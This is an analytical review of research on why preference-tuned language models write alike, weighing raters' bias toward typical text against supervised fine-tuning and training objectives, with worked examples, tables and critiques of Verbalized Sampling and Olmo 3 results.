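People can stop counting ease in an object's favor once they notice where the ease comes from. Psychologists call this discounting. Winkielman and Fazendeiro demonstrated it by repeating their word-and-picture experiment while playing a strange new-age piece at half speed. They told some participants that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, and others that it might affect how they felt about the pictures.

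The first group still preferred pictures that followed a related word, but the second group no longer did. Reber and colleagues infer that people base their judgement on the pleasant feeling that ease produces, rather than on the ease itself. People ignore this feeling when they believe something else might have caused it, even if, like the music here, it didn't.

Obvious repetition backfires, possibly because a person who notices that the same picture keeps coming back can attribute its familiarity to the experimenter and discount it. A rater who has just read forty answers that open with the same compliment might discount the compliment in the forty-first for the same reason. A rater seeing it for the first time that day has no reason to do so.

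Discounting may help less against smooth prose. Schwarz has suggested that people discount ease when its source is unrelated to the object, such as a repeated slide, but not when the source is a feature of the object, such as symmetry or prototypicality. This idea was still untested when Reber and colleagues wrote. If it is correct, telling raters that they tend to favor easy text may achieve little, because they can reply, often correctly, that being easy to read is part of what makes a text good.

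Asking people for reasons can change their choices, though not always for the better. In an experiment that Reber and colleagues cite, Wilson and others had people choose a poster to take home and asked some of them to explain what they liked about it. Those who explained enjoyed their posters less at home. Developers who require raters to justify their choices may therefore weaken the raters' preference for text that is easy to read, but they may also move the ratings away from what readers enjoy.

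### Recent work on faces and posters

López and Triesch (2026), in *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, tried to measure ease with a generative model, which is also what researchers do when they use a language model to measure typicality. They trained variational autoencoders on photographs of faces. This kind of network compresses an image into a short code, in this case 128 numbers, and then reconstructs the image from the code. The researchers define how hard a face is to process as the sum of two costs:

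difficulty = distortion + rate

The distortion is higher when the reconstruction is less accurate, and the rate is higher when the code that represents the face is more unusual. The negative of their sum is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which can never exceed the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the image. The ELBO is therefore closely related to the log-likelihood of a text.

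The networks' training data included no attractiveness ratings. López and Triesch then applied the networks to 597 new faces that people had already rated for attractiveness, comparing faces within groups of the same ethnicity and gender. Faces that were easier for the networks tended to have higher ratings, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.32. This held for all 12 networks, which the researchers had trained on four collections of photographs.

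The relationship is consistent but modest, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in ratings. When the researchers instead used some of the ratings to find the direction in the networks' codes that best matched attractiveness, they could predict the ratings of other faces with a correlation of about 0.53. A measure fitted to ratings has an advantage, but the gap still shows that much of what people find attractive in a face isn't captured by how easy the face is to encode. The correlation also doesn't prove that ease of encoding makes a face attractive. Networks of this kind reproduce smooth areas better than fine detail, so clear skin might make a face both easier to reconstruct and more attractive.

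*Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (Chen and Jiao, 2026) tests whether people who see several options at once favor those in the middle. Although the title mentions AI, the researchers made the posters by hand to control how much the options differed. They arranged the designs for each of eight themes on a scale from sparse to busy. Fifty people saw the posters in sets of eight and picked their favorite from each set. Some sets covered the whole scale, while others contained only designs close to the middle.

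In the varied sets, people picked one of the two central designs 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. In the similar sets, the figure was 34%. The comparison is unreliable because the paper's list of positions for the similar sets has four designs at the center, but only two count as central choices. That would lower the 34% but doesn't affect the 56%.

Chen and Jiao suggest that people automatically form an impression of the average of a set and are drawn toward it. They acknowledge that people may instead avoid extremes or prefer a compromise. The middle poster may also be better than a nearly empty one or one crammed with decoration, and the experiment has no separate measure of quality.

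If the effect is real, it could influence preference data when raters see many answers together, as the InstructGPT labelers did. It couldn't work the same way when a rater compares only two, because two answers have no middle. A rater could still prefer whichever is closer to the kind of answer they are used to, but that preference would come from past experience, and the poster experiment doesn't test for it.

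### From pictures to text

Some of the studies that Reber and colleagues review use strings of letters, which makes them closer to language. Whittlesea and Shimizu found that people rate invented words such as "hension" as pleasant and feel they have seen them before. "Hension" follows English spelling patterns, so it is easier to read than people expect an invented word to be.

Researchers have also taught people new habits in the laboratory using artificial grammars, which are sets of rules about which letters may follow which. Gordon and Holyoak had participants study strings that obeyed such rules, then asked how much they liked some new strings. Participants preferred the new strings that obeyed the rules. Buchner showed that people also process such strings more easily. He hid each string behind a black mask, removed the mask a few pixels at a time, and found that people identified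 grammatical strings sooner.

In later experiments by Newell and Bright, people liked grammatical strings more only when the test conditions matched those in which they had studied. A mismatch did not affect their judgements of whether a string was grammatical. Apparently, people need to find something easy to process in order to like it, even when they know it follows the rules.

This is the closest laboratory parallel to typicality bias in text. People absorb the regularities of what they have read, find new examples easier to process when they follow those regularities, and like them more. But the letter strings had no meaning, so participants had little to judge besides how easy they were to process. A chatbot's answer can be wrong, dull, funny or useful, and any of these could matter more to a rater than a small difference in how easily it reads.

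Studying fluency in real prose also requires a way to measure how easy the text is to read. Surprisal, which is how unpredictable a word is given the words before it, is a reasonable candidate because readers generally spend longer on words with higher surprisal. Reading time measures effort, though, not enjoyment. Readers may slow down at a pun or a good metaphor because they are enjoying it.

A base model's log-likelihood is only a rough guide to how easy a person will find a text, partly because a large model is trained on far more text than anyone could read. It may easily predict the next phrase of a standard insurance contract or the surname of an obscure chemist, where most readers would have to slow down. A larger model can therefore get better at predicting text without getting better at predicting what people find easy. Hardly anyone enjoys reading boilerplate contracts, even though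 their wording is highly typical.

A test based on log-likelihood could miss a real preference for ease if raters favor text that people find easy but that is not especially probable under the model. It could also count a preference for correctness as a preference for the familiar if raters favor probable text because it contains fewer mistakes.

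## How a small preference for typical text could narrow a model

Zhang and colleagues expressed the explanation from taste as a formula for how much a given preference for typical text should narrow a model. They estimated the strength of that preference from ratings of chatbot answers. They posted the paper on October 1, 2025, and had revised it twice by October 10. In the abstract they presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they still claim that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse. Other researchers have begun to repeat the claim. For example, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists the bias as a root cause of mode collapse.

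The formula is correct given its assumptions, and the ratings show a preference for typical text. But they are hard to combine because the formula and the estimate measure typicality in different units.

### The argument

The first step is to split an answer's reward into parts. For a prompt x and an answer y, Zhang and colleagues write

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's true utility, meaning how well it does what the user wanted. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, so its logarithm measures how typical the answer is. The weight α is the strength of the raters' typicality bias, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. When α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

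The second step puts this reward into the exact solution for preference tuning, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r / β). The typicality term contributes exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

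The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them. When γ is 2, an answer that was ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely.

The last step is to consider answers with equal true utility. There may be dozens of equally good jokes about coffee. They differ only in the first factor, so typicality determines how often the model tells each one. If α were zero, γ would be 1 and the tuned model would tell the jokes in the same proportions as the base model. If α is positive, the common jokes become more common and the rare ones rarer. As γ grows, the model comes closer to telling only the joke that the base model tells most often. The effect resembles sampling from the base model at a temperature of 1/γ.

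On this argument, typicality bias could narrow a model even if the training method had no faults. A perfect reward model would predict the raters' choices exactly, including their bias, and a perfect optimizer would then optimize the model against those predictions. Skobelev and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the work. If the argument is right, better reward models of the usual kind won't restore variety, because the bias is in the choices they are trained on.

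The formula simplifies by using π_ref both to measure typicality and as the reference model for the KL penalty. In practice, the KL reference is usually the SFT model. If typicality is still measured with the base model, the tuned probabilities are proportional to the SFT model's probabilities times the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β. Typical answers still gain probability, but the SFT model may already have lost some variety during SFT, and the formula doesn't explain that earlier loss.

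### Do raters prefer typical answers?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as the true utility and helpfulness as the reward. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and measured each answer's typicality as its average log-likelihood per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict from the difference in typicality which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

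The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. When one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of having the higher rating were 1.42 times as high under Llama and 1.47 times as high under GLM. This means it would be rated higher in about 59% of comparisons instead of 50%. The paper also reports an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points, but that is the change from being one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to being one standard deviation more typical, or roughly from 41% to 59%.

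The researchers repeated the analysis with 28,283 pairs, including those that differed in correctness, and added that difference to the model. The estimates of α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49. The bias therefore doesn't depend on selecting tied pairs.

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler measure for four other datasets because most of them have no separate ratings of correctness. They took 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood. Across five base models, this happened in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. If differences in typicality roughly follow a bell curve, the HelpSteer estimates imply a rate of about 57% for the tied pairs, which is consistent with that range.

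The simpler measure cannot separate bias from good judgement, because the preferred answer may be both better and more typical. People also didn't supply all the preferences in the four datasets. GPT-4 labeled the pairs in UltraFeedback, so a preference for typical text there is evidence about GPT-4 and not directly about people. Skywork Preference combines different kinds of labels. The other two datasets, one of summaries and one a successor to HelpSteer, have human judgements.

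The rates were generally higher when the base model was larger. This may be because larger models are better at measuring how conventional a text is. It may also be because they are better at predicting good text, in which case the higher rates would reflect quality, not familiarity. The trend is therefore hard to use as evidence for either explanation.

HelpSteer provides the better evidence, but two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. For example, one correct account of how a vaccine works may be clearer and more complete than another. Raters have good reason to call that account more helpful, and if clear explanations also tend to be predictable, the estimate of α will include a reward for clarity. Length could have a similar effect. Language models usually predict the later parts of a text more easily because they have more context, so a longer answer tends to have a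 higher average log-likelihood. If raters also find longer answers more helpful, length explains some of their apparent preference for typical text. A stricter test would match pairs on clarity, completeness and length as well as correctness.

The dataset also doesn't show what raters want from fiction and poetry. The argument matters most where many answers are equally good, as with stories and jokes, but rating a poem for correctness makes little sense. α could differ for such writing. People who ask for a joke presumably want to be surprised, so they might prefer a less typical one. They might also find an unusual joke harder to understand and choose a familiar one. We can't tell which tendency is stronger from an estimate based on general questions.

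### Four metaphors

An example with invented probabilities, not taken from the paper, shows what the estimate would mean for a model. Suppose the base model chooses among four equally good metaphors for time: a river with probability 0.50, a thief with 0.30, a weaver with 0.15 and a glacier with 0.05. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, then γ is 1 + α/β, or 6.7. The river's share rises to 97% and the thief's falls to 3%. The weaver appears about once in 3,300 answers, and the glacier about once in five million.

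This looks like mode collapse, and it comes from a bias that changes a typical choice between two answers by only a few percentage points. But the calculation mixes two units. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, while π_ref in the formula is the probability of the whole answer. For an answer of n tokens, the log-likelihood of the whole is n times the average. If all the answers have the same length, the matching formula is therefore

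γ = 1 + α / (nβ)

For answers of 100 tokens, γ is only about 1.06. The table shows the result for several lengths, using the same α and β.

| Length in tokens | γ | River | Thief | Weaver | Glacier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (base model) | 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 6.70 | 97% | 3% | 0.03% | 0.00002% |
| 10 | 1.57 | 61% | 28% | 9% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1.29 | 56% | 29% | 12% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 1.06 | 51% | 30% | 14% | 4.5% |

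A γ of 6.7 is like sampling at a temperature of 0.15, which produces nearly the same answer every time. A γ of 1.06 is like sampling at about 0.95, which few users would notice is different from 1.

The ratings are inconsistent with a weight of 0.57 on the log-likelihood of the whole answer. The odds ratios and the estimates of α imply that one standard deviation in the tied pairs was about 0.6 in log-likelihood per token. Two 100-token answers that far apart would differ by 60 in total log-likelihood, which a weight of 0.57 would turn into a reward difference of 34. Raters would then choose the more typical answer practically every time, but they chose it only about 59% of the time.

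For the short river and glacier sentences from earlier, an α of 0.57 implies that raters would choose the river sentence 71% of the time. If the same two words appear in otherwise identical 200-token answers, the figure is 50.3%, so training would have very little preference to amplify.

However, the average may understate how much a single idea matters. A reader gives a strange metaphor at the center of a long answer more weight than one word out of 200. If raters react strongly to the central idea, they could have a strong preference for the river that the estimated α misses. Measuring that preference would require pairs of answers that differ only in the idea, because it can't be recovered from averages over whole answers.

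### Style and wording

Correcting for length weakens the argument more for some kinds of sameness than for others. A metaphor may change only one or two words, so its effect on the average shrinks as the answer gets longer, but a style changes words throughout the answer, so its effect doesn't shrink.

Suppose a base model writes half its answers in a plain style and half in an unusual one. All the answers are equally useful, but the plain ones' average log-likelihood per token is 0.6 higher, about one standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs. With the same α and β, tuning multiplies the odds of the plain style by exp(0.57 × 0.6 / 0.1), or about 31. The plain style's share rises from 50% to 97%, regardless of answer length.

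Typicality bias could therefore make a model's prose much more uniform while barely changing how often it picks a common idea in a long answer. This would fit *emb-diversity*, which found that model essays varied much less than human essays in style but about as much in meaning. The repeated plots that Xu and colleagues found fit less well, unless a typical plot also makes the wording of the whole story more predictable.

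A preference for typical text can favor a stock phrase at the expense of a more common idea, because the formula raises the probability of each text to a power and a single idea can appear in many texts. Suppose the river metaphor has 50 equally likely wordings, each with probability 0.01, while the glacier metaphor has one stock wording with probability 0.05. The base model then uses the river ten times as often as the glacier. If γ is 2, each river text has a weight of 0.0001, or 0.005 in total, and the glacier text has a weight of 0.0025, so the river is only twice as common.

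### What could make the effect larger

One possible answer, based on the table, is that many of the best-known examples of mode collapse are short. A joke may take 20 tokens and the name of a state one or two. The estimated bias could noticeably narrow answers this short, though at 10 tokens the river still has only 61% of the answers. Even a one-sentence metaphor is usually too long for this calculation to match the result from Schaeffer and colleagues, who found the river in 85% of answers with a single metaphor. The base model's own preference for the river might make up the difference, but the river's share would have to be well above 50% before tuning.

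A smaller β would also strengthen the effect. At 100 tokens, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 gives the river the same 61% share it has at 10 tokens, and reducing it to 0.001 gives 97%. But a smaller β amplifies every difference in reward, including real differences in quality and errors in the reward model. At a β of 0.001, a reward difference of just 0.01 would make the model collapse onto the higher-scoring answer, whether that was the river or the glacier, although raters would choose that answer only 50.25% of the time. Exact ties are rare, so typicality would seldom decide the outcome at a very small β.

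Developers can also repeat the tuning with new comparisons. If each round penalizes distance from the previous round's model and the raters' bias stays the same, ten rounds at a β of 0.1 have the same effect as one round at 0.01. It would take 100 rounds to give the river 97% of the 100-token answers. The process would go faster if raters' idea of what is typical moved with the model, as it might if they grew used to chatbot prose. Each round would then multiply γ by about 1.06, but it would still take about 34 rounds for the river to reach 97%.

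γ also depends on the training loss. Some versions of DPO divide each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. This makes the units agree, and for answers of equal length γ is again 1 + α/β. With a β of 0.1, such a loss would give the 97% figure even for long answers. However, it also multiplies the effect of any difference in true utility by the length of the answer, so two answers would have to be very nearly equal in quality for typicality to determine which one the model favors. A developer might also choose a larger β with this loss, which would reduce γ.

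Finally, real training may not stop at the solution the formula describes. If it continues too long, the model can exploit the reward in ways raters never intended. *ECHO* (2026) describes a collapse of this kind during long preference optimization. Training added a shared offset to the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities for the next token. The researchers estimated the offset from 80 rejected answers and stopped the collapse by subtracting half of it from a collapsed model's logits as the model wrote.

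When the researchers corrected only the token that had taken over the output, a rare Cyrillic token took its place. Hardly any rater would find that token conventional, and a base model would seldom predict it in an English answer, so this collapse doesn't look like the result of a preference for familiar text. Over-optimization can therefore destroy variety without making the text more typical. It might amplify a typicality bias in other cases, but a loss of variety after long training isn't evidence that it did.

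A direct test would compare two models that differ only in their preference data. Researchers could remove the bias from one dataset, for instance by balancing pairs of equally good answers so that the typical one wins half the time, and leave the other dataset unchanged. If the model trained on the corrected data kept much more variety, the bias would be an important cause of narrowing. Zhang and colleagues call reducing bias in reward models a promising future step, but their own remedy works on finished models.

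### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a prompting method they call Verbalized Sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of a single joke. The full version tells the model to sample at random, either from the whole distribution or only from answers with a probability below 0.10.

They argue that the most typical answer depends on the kind of prompt. If the prompt asks for one joke, the most typical answer is the joke the base model is most likely to produce. If it asks for a list, the most typical answer is a list of different jokes, and picking from the list at random gives each joke the same chance. If it asks for jokes with probabilities, the most typical answer can describe how often each joke occurs in the training data. Sampling jokes by those probabilities would then restore the base model's variety, even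 though the model always gives its most typical response.

Their proof starts with a model that has collapsed completely, so that each prompt produces a single response. It then shows that a response listing answers with their probabilities can represent the base model's distribution. It does not show that the collapsed model will write the right probabilities, and the researchers say they assume a sufficiently accurate model here. The proof also does not use α, so it would work equally well for a model that had collapsed because of its SFT examples or a badly chosen β. The prompt's success therefore cannot show why the model collapsed.

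Zhang and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. The answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests, as measured by embeddings. When asked directly for a joke about cars, one model gave the same pun about a fork in the road five times. With Verbalized Sampling it gave five different jokes, including one about a sheep that drives a Lamborghini, though most were corny.

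More capable models benefited more. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as their smaller versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which judged the quality of the writing, gave some lower scores to answers from the basic version of the method, but scores dropped less for the larger models. Two more elaborate versions, one of which has the model reason before it answers, raised the larger models' quality scores.

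People also noticed the variety. For each type of writing, 30 annotators rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Type of writing | One answer at a time | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced almost all of the improvement, and asking for probabilities added only 0.08. One simple explanation is that the model can see the jokes it has already told and avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate conversations. The list helped much less with poems and stories, where asking for probabilities seems to have produced a further improvement. The request may lead the model to recall how common different answers are, as the theory suggests, or it may just signal that the user wants unusual ones.

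Verbalized Sampling also helped at different stages of training. Zhang and colleagues measured the semantic diversity of poems from successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, the score stayed at around 30% across the stages, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's.

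The prompt already raised the score from 20.8% to about 30% after SFT but before DPO, when the model had not yet learned from any comparisons. If the prompt worked by undoing the effect of raters' choices, it should have made little difference at that stage. This suggests that it counteracts narrowing from more than one source, although raters' choices may have had some effect even then, because earlier preference tuning could have shaped some of the SFT examples. DPO then halved the variety of direct answers. Typicality bias would predict such a drop, but other effects of the same training might also have caused it.

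### Asking for a list

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared Verbalized Sampling with a simpler prompt asking the model to list as many valid answers as it can. They measured diversity coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers. Repeating an answer adds nothing to the score, and a new answer adds little if it is bad.

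They tested both requests with Llama 8B and GPT-4o. The simple questions, such as naming a country in North America, have a fixed set of correct answers. The open-ended ones include requests for jokes. The table shows coverage after 50 answers, with results for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt in the last column. That version puts its instructions in the system prompt, which normally comes before the user's message.

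| Questions and model | List | List with probabilities | List, system prompt | Original Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| Simple, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Open-ended, Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that Verbalized Sampling performs about as well as their list request, or worse. Adding probabilities to that request helped in one of the four cases and hurt in the other three. Switching to the system-prompt version of the list request made a bigger difference than adding probabilities, at least on the simple questions, so the comparison puts the original method at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to probabilities. When both requests used the system prompt, the one with probabilities did as well as or better than the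 plain list.

These results cover only two models, neither of them recent, and the benefits of Verbalized Sampling may be larger for more capable ones. The measure also takes its quality scores from a reward model. If that model scores typical text higher, it will undervalue the unusual answers that either request produces. Still, the comparison weakens the idea that stating probabilities is what restores variety. According to the theory, a list should reproduce the base model's distribution less accurately than a set of answers with probabilities, because a list treats common and rare answers alike, but a user who only wants many different answers may not need that distribution.

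Asking for a list also lowers the quality of the answers. Liu and colleagues had 18 models produce 50 answers to each question, one at a time, in pairs or all in one list. With a randomly chosen model for each question, the number of distinct answers rose from 13.7 with single requests to 27.8 with lists, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. Answers near the end of a list tended to be worse, and on another set of questions, the answers in lists were only about a third as long. Some of the variety may be missing because the alternatives are weaker, which is a reason to leave them out when giving one answer at a time.

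### What prompting reveals about the cause

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that prompting would not help if tuning had erased the alternatives. They are responding to Jiang and colleagues, who concluded that developers would need to change how they train models, partly because min-p sampling failed to restore much variety. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may simply not increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods that work on a finished model. When they tried different prompts, variety as measured by embeddings reliably increased.

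Some models also offer alternatives without being asked. When asked for a single metaphor for time, the models compared it to 37 things in total, but 26 of these appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Those answers resemble responses to a request for a list.

A preference for typical text would leave alternatives available, because raising probabilities to a power makes rare answers rarer but never reduces them to zero, and a new prompt can bring them back. But SFT on one good answer per prompt could also teach a model to give its most likely answer without losing the others. The recovery of variety is evidence against a permanent loss of alternatives, but it is consistent with both explanations.

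The formula makes one prediction that could help separate them. Raising probabilities to a power doesn't change their order, so among equally good answers of similar length, the tuned model's favorite should also be the base model's favorite. Zhang and colleagues asked for the name of a US state, a question with 50 equally correct answers. Direct requests produced California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. With Verbalized Sampling, the stated probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of training text. New York comes ahead of California in the researchers' chart of those frequencies.

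If the base model ranked the states in the same order, typicality bias alone should have made New York the tuned model's favorite. But the counts are a poor guide to the base model's answers, because many mentions of New York refer to the city, and people who write about a state are rarely answering a request to name one. A better test would ask the base model the same question and compare its order with the tuned model's. Researchers could do this for any question with many short, equally good answers. If the favorites often differed, raters' preference for typical text could not be the whole explanation, even for the short answers where the formula predicts the strongest effect.

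## The view that training data and objectives do the narrowing

The poems that Zhang and colleagues collected from Tulu 3 lost more than half of their variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before the model had learned from any comparison between answers. This suggests that training data and objectives may make models write alike. Developers train models to imitate a narrow set of examples and then to maximize a score, and either step could reduce variety even if raters had no liking for the familiar.

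Testing this view requires measurements after each stage of training. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that studies of creative writing usually compare a base model with a single finished version, which can't show which stage reduced variety. The Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues is more informative because it covers every stage.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters, from three lines of training that share a base model. The Think line went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from the teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line went through the same three stages with data from more sources. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

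Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The 15 tasks included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers measured variety with distinct word sequences, average cosine distance, the Vendi score and the classifier that detects contradictions. The table shows changes in average cosine distance across all tasks, as a percentage of the base model's score.

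| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened during SFT, and this was true on all 15 tasks. The Instruct line's SFT began from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That starting model had already lost 62%, and further SFT on broader data made it more varied, reducing the loss to 38%. Karouzos and colleagues credit the larger number of sources, though they add that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

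DPO removed only 4 points from the Think line, which had little variety left, and 23 from the Instruct line, which had more. On three mathematics and programming tasks, it made the Think model slightly more varied. These figures therefore don't measure how strongly DPO narrows a model in general. If DPO had come first, it might have caused most of the loss.

Both lines ended with about the same amount of variety. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when a model loses variety but not how much remains at the end. Two lines are weak evidence that the remaining amount doesn't depend on the data, especially when one line descends from the other.

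The story results are the most relevant to prose. The Vendi score, which estimates how many different items a set contains, was 6.9 for 16 stories from the base model and about 2.6 for 16 from either finished model. Yet GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons. None of their training rewards concerned stories, so this shows only that reinforcement learning on other tasks had little effect on their fiction.

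Some of the decline in variety is harmless because it comes from the model making fewer kinds of mistakes. On six tasks with answers that a program can check, the researchers measured variety again among the correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline remained, but on one set of programming problems, less than 10% did. Stories have no correct answers, so we can't use the same calculation to find how much of the decline from 6.9 to 2.6 came from dropping bad stories.

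The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think models repetitive. When the models answered without reasoning, variety stayed the same on almost every task. Stories were a small exception, as their average cosine distance rose by 0.046, but training had lowered it by 0.34.

### Taste passed on by teacher models

The explanation from taste could still account for these results. The teachers had already been through preference tuning, so the student could acquire raters' taste by imitating the teachers. The loss would then appear during SFT even though it began with raters.

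The Instruct line counts somewhat against this reply. Its SFT examples included answers from GPT models, which human comparisons helped to shape, and training on these examples made the student's output more varied. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because the new data also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning traces and adding examples of calling software functions.

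Imitating two teachers would also narrow a student model's writing, whatever the teachers' taste. If both teachers wrote eccentric prose, the student would too, and readers would still learn to predict it. Inherited taste therefore explains why model prose is conventional better than it explains why the prose varies so little. To separate conventionality from lack of variety, researchers could train one student on answers from preference-tuned models and another on answers from people, using the same prompts and equally varied answers. If taste is inherited, the first student should write more typical prose, even if both students' writing is equally varied.

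A second reply is that the DPO losses of 4 and 23 points are weak evidence about human taste, because neither line's preference pairs consist of ordinary human ratings. The Think line's pairs came from Delta Learning, which takes the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. The Instruct line added pairs that a GPT model had judged. If that judge favored typical answers, those pairs may explain part of the Instruct line's larger loss.

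Other studies have found larger effects from preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Peeperkorn and others (2025) in which DPO caused the steepest drop in the variety of stories. Skobelev and colleagues describe a study by Kirk and others (2024) in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. The stage that reduces variety most appears to depend on the model and the task.

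### Collapse without a biased rater

Preference tuning could also narrow a model for reasons unrelated to what raters like. The simplest training objective is to maximize the average reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine that 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Even an accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, so the model maximizes its average reward by always giving that answer, and its output no longer reflects the preference of the other 49%.

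Training can narrow a model's output even when several answers are equally good. As Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, a model that always gives one of those answers receives the same reward as a model that gives them all. The objective therefore does not favour keeping the others.

Developers normally add a KL penalty, which discourages narrowing. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only opposes a pressure that the reward term keeps exerting, so the outcome depends on how carefully developers balance the two. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) go further in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They show that with common settings, the best possible model under the combined objective concentrates on one kind of answer, so a better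 training algorithm would only reach that model more reliably.

Their argument starts from the exact solution described earlier. For any two answers A and B, it implies

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

The first factor is how much more often the reference model produces A than B. The second depends on the difference in reward between them. Either factor can make the result lopsided.

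Suppose the SFT model compares time to a river in 90% of its outputs and to a glacier in the other 10%. The table shows the river's share after tuning if raters are evenly split, if 51% prefer the river, and if 51% prefer the glacier. A 51% majority corresponds to a reward difference of 0.04.

| β | Evenly split | 51% prefer the river | 51% prefer the glacier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.4% | 89.6% |
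| 0.1 | 90% | 93.1% | 85.8% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 99.8% | 14.1% |
| 0.001 | 90% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

When raters are evenly split, the rewards are equal and tuning leaves the river at 90% for every value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that weakening the penalty that keeps the model close to the SFT model does not help rare answers that score no better than common ones. If SFT has already made a model repetitive, preference tuning with evenly split raters will keep it repetitive.

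The other two columns show how a weak penalty amplifies a slight majority, whichever answer that majority favors. The majority needn't reflect familiarity, since two percentage points could come from a few raters who happen to like rivers or from noise in the reward model.

The objective alone explains why a model might settle on one answer, but not why that answer should be conventional. Explaining that requires either a reference model or raters that already favor conventional answers. Similar training data or similar taste among raters would also explain why competing companies' models settle on the same answer, even though random errors in their reward models should send them in different directions.

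Some models settle on answers that seem unusual. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Lanchantin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the first name Astrid to more than 10% of the people it invented. However, asking for something random may make an obvious answer like Paris less likely, even in a base model. Someone would have to give a base model the same requests to find out whether these models have collapsed onto atypical answers.

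### An experiment with no taste in the reward

Lanchantin and colleagues showed collapse under a reward that has nothing to do with taste. They asked the model to invent a person by giving a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. A correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0, so the choice of name, city or job did not affect the reward.

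Variety here is the number of different names, cities or jobs divided by the number of valid answers, averaged across the three categories. It was 20.4% after DPO on a fixed set of the model's own answers, and 8.5% when the model kept producing new answers to train on. Both versions got the format right more than 99% of the time, so the second was less varied without being noticeably more correct.

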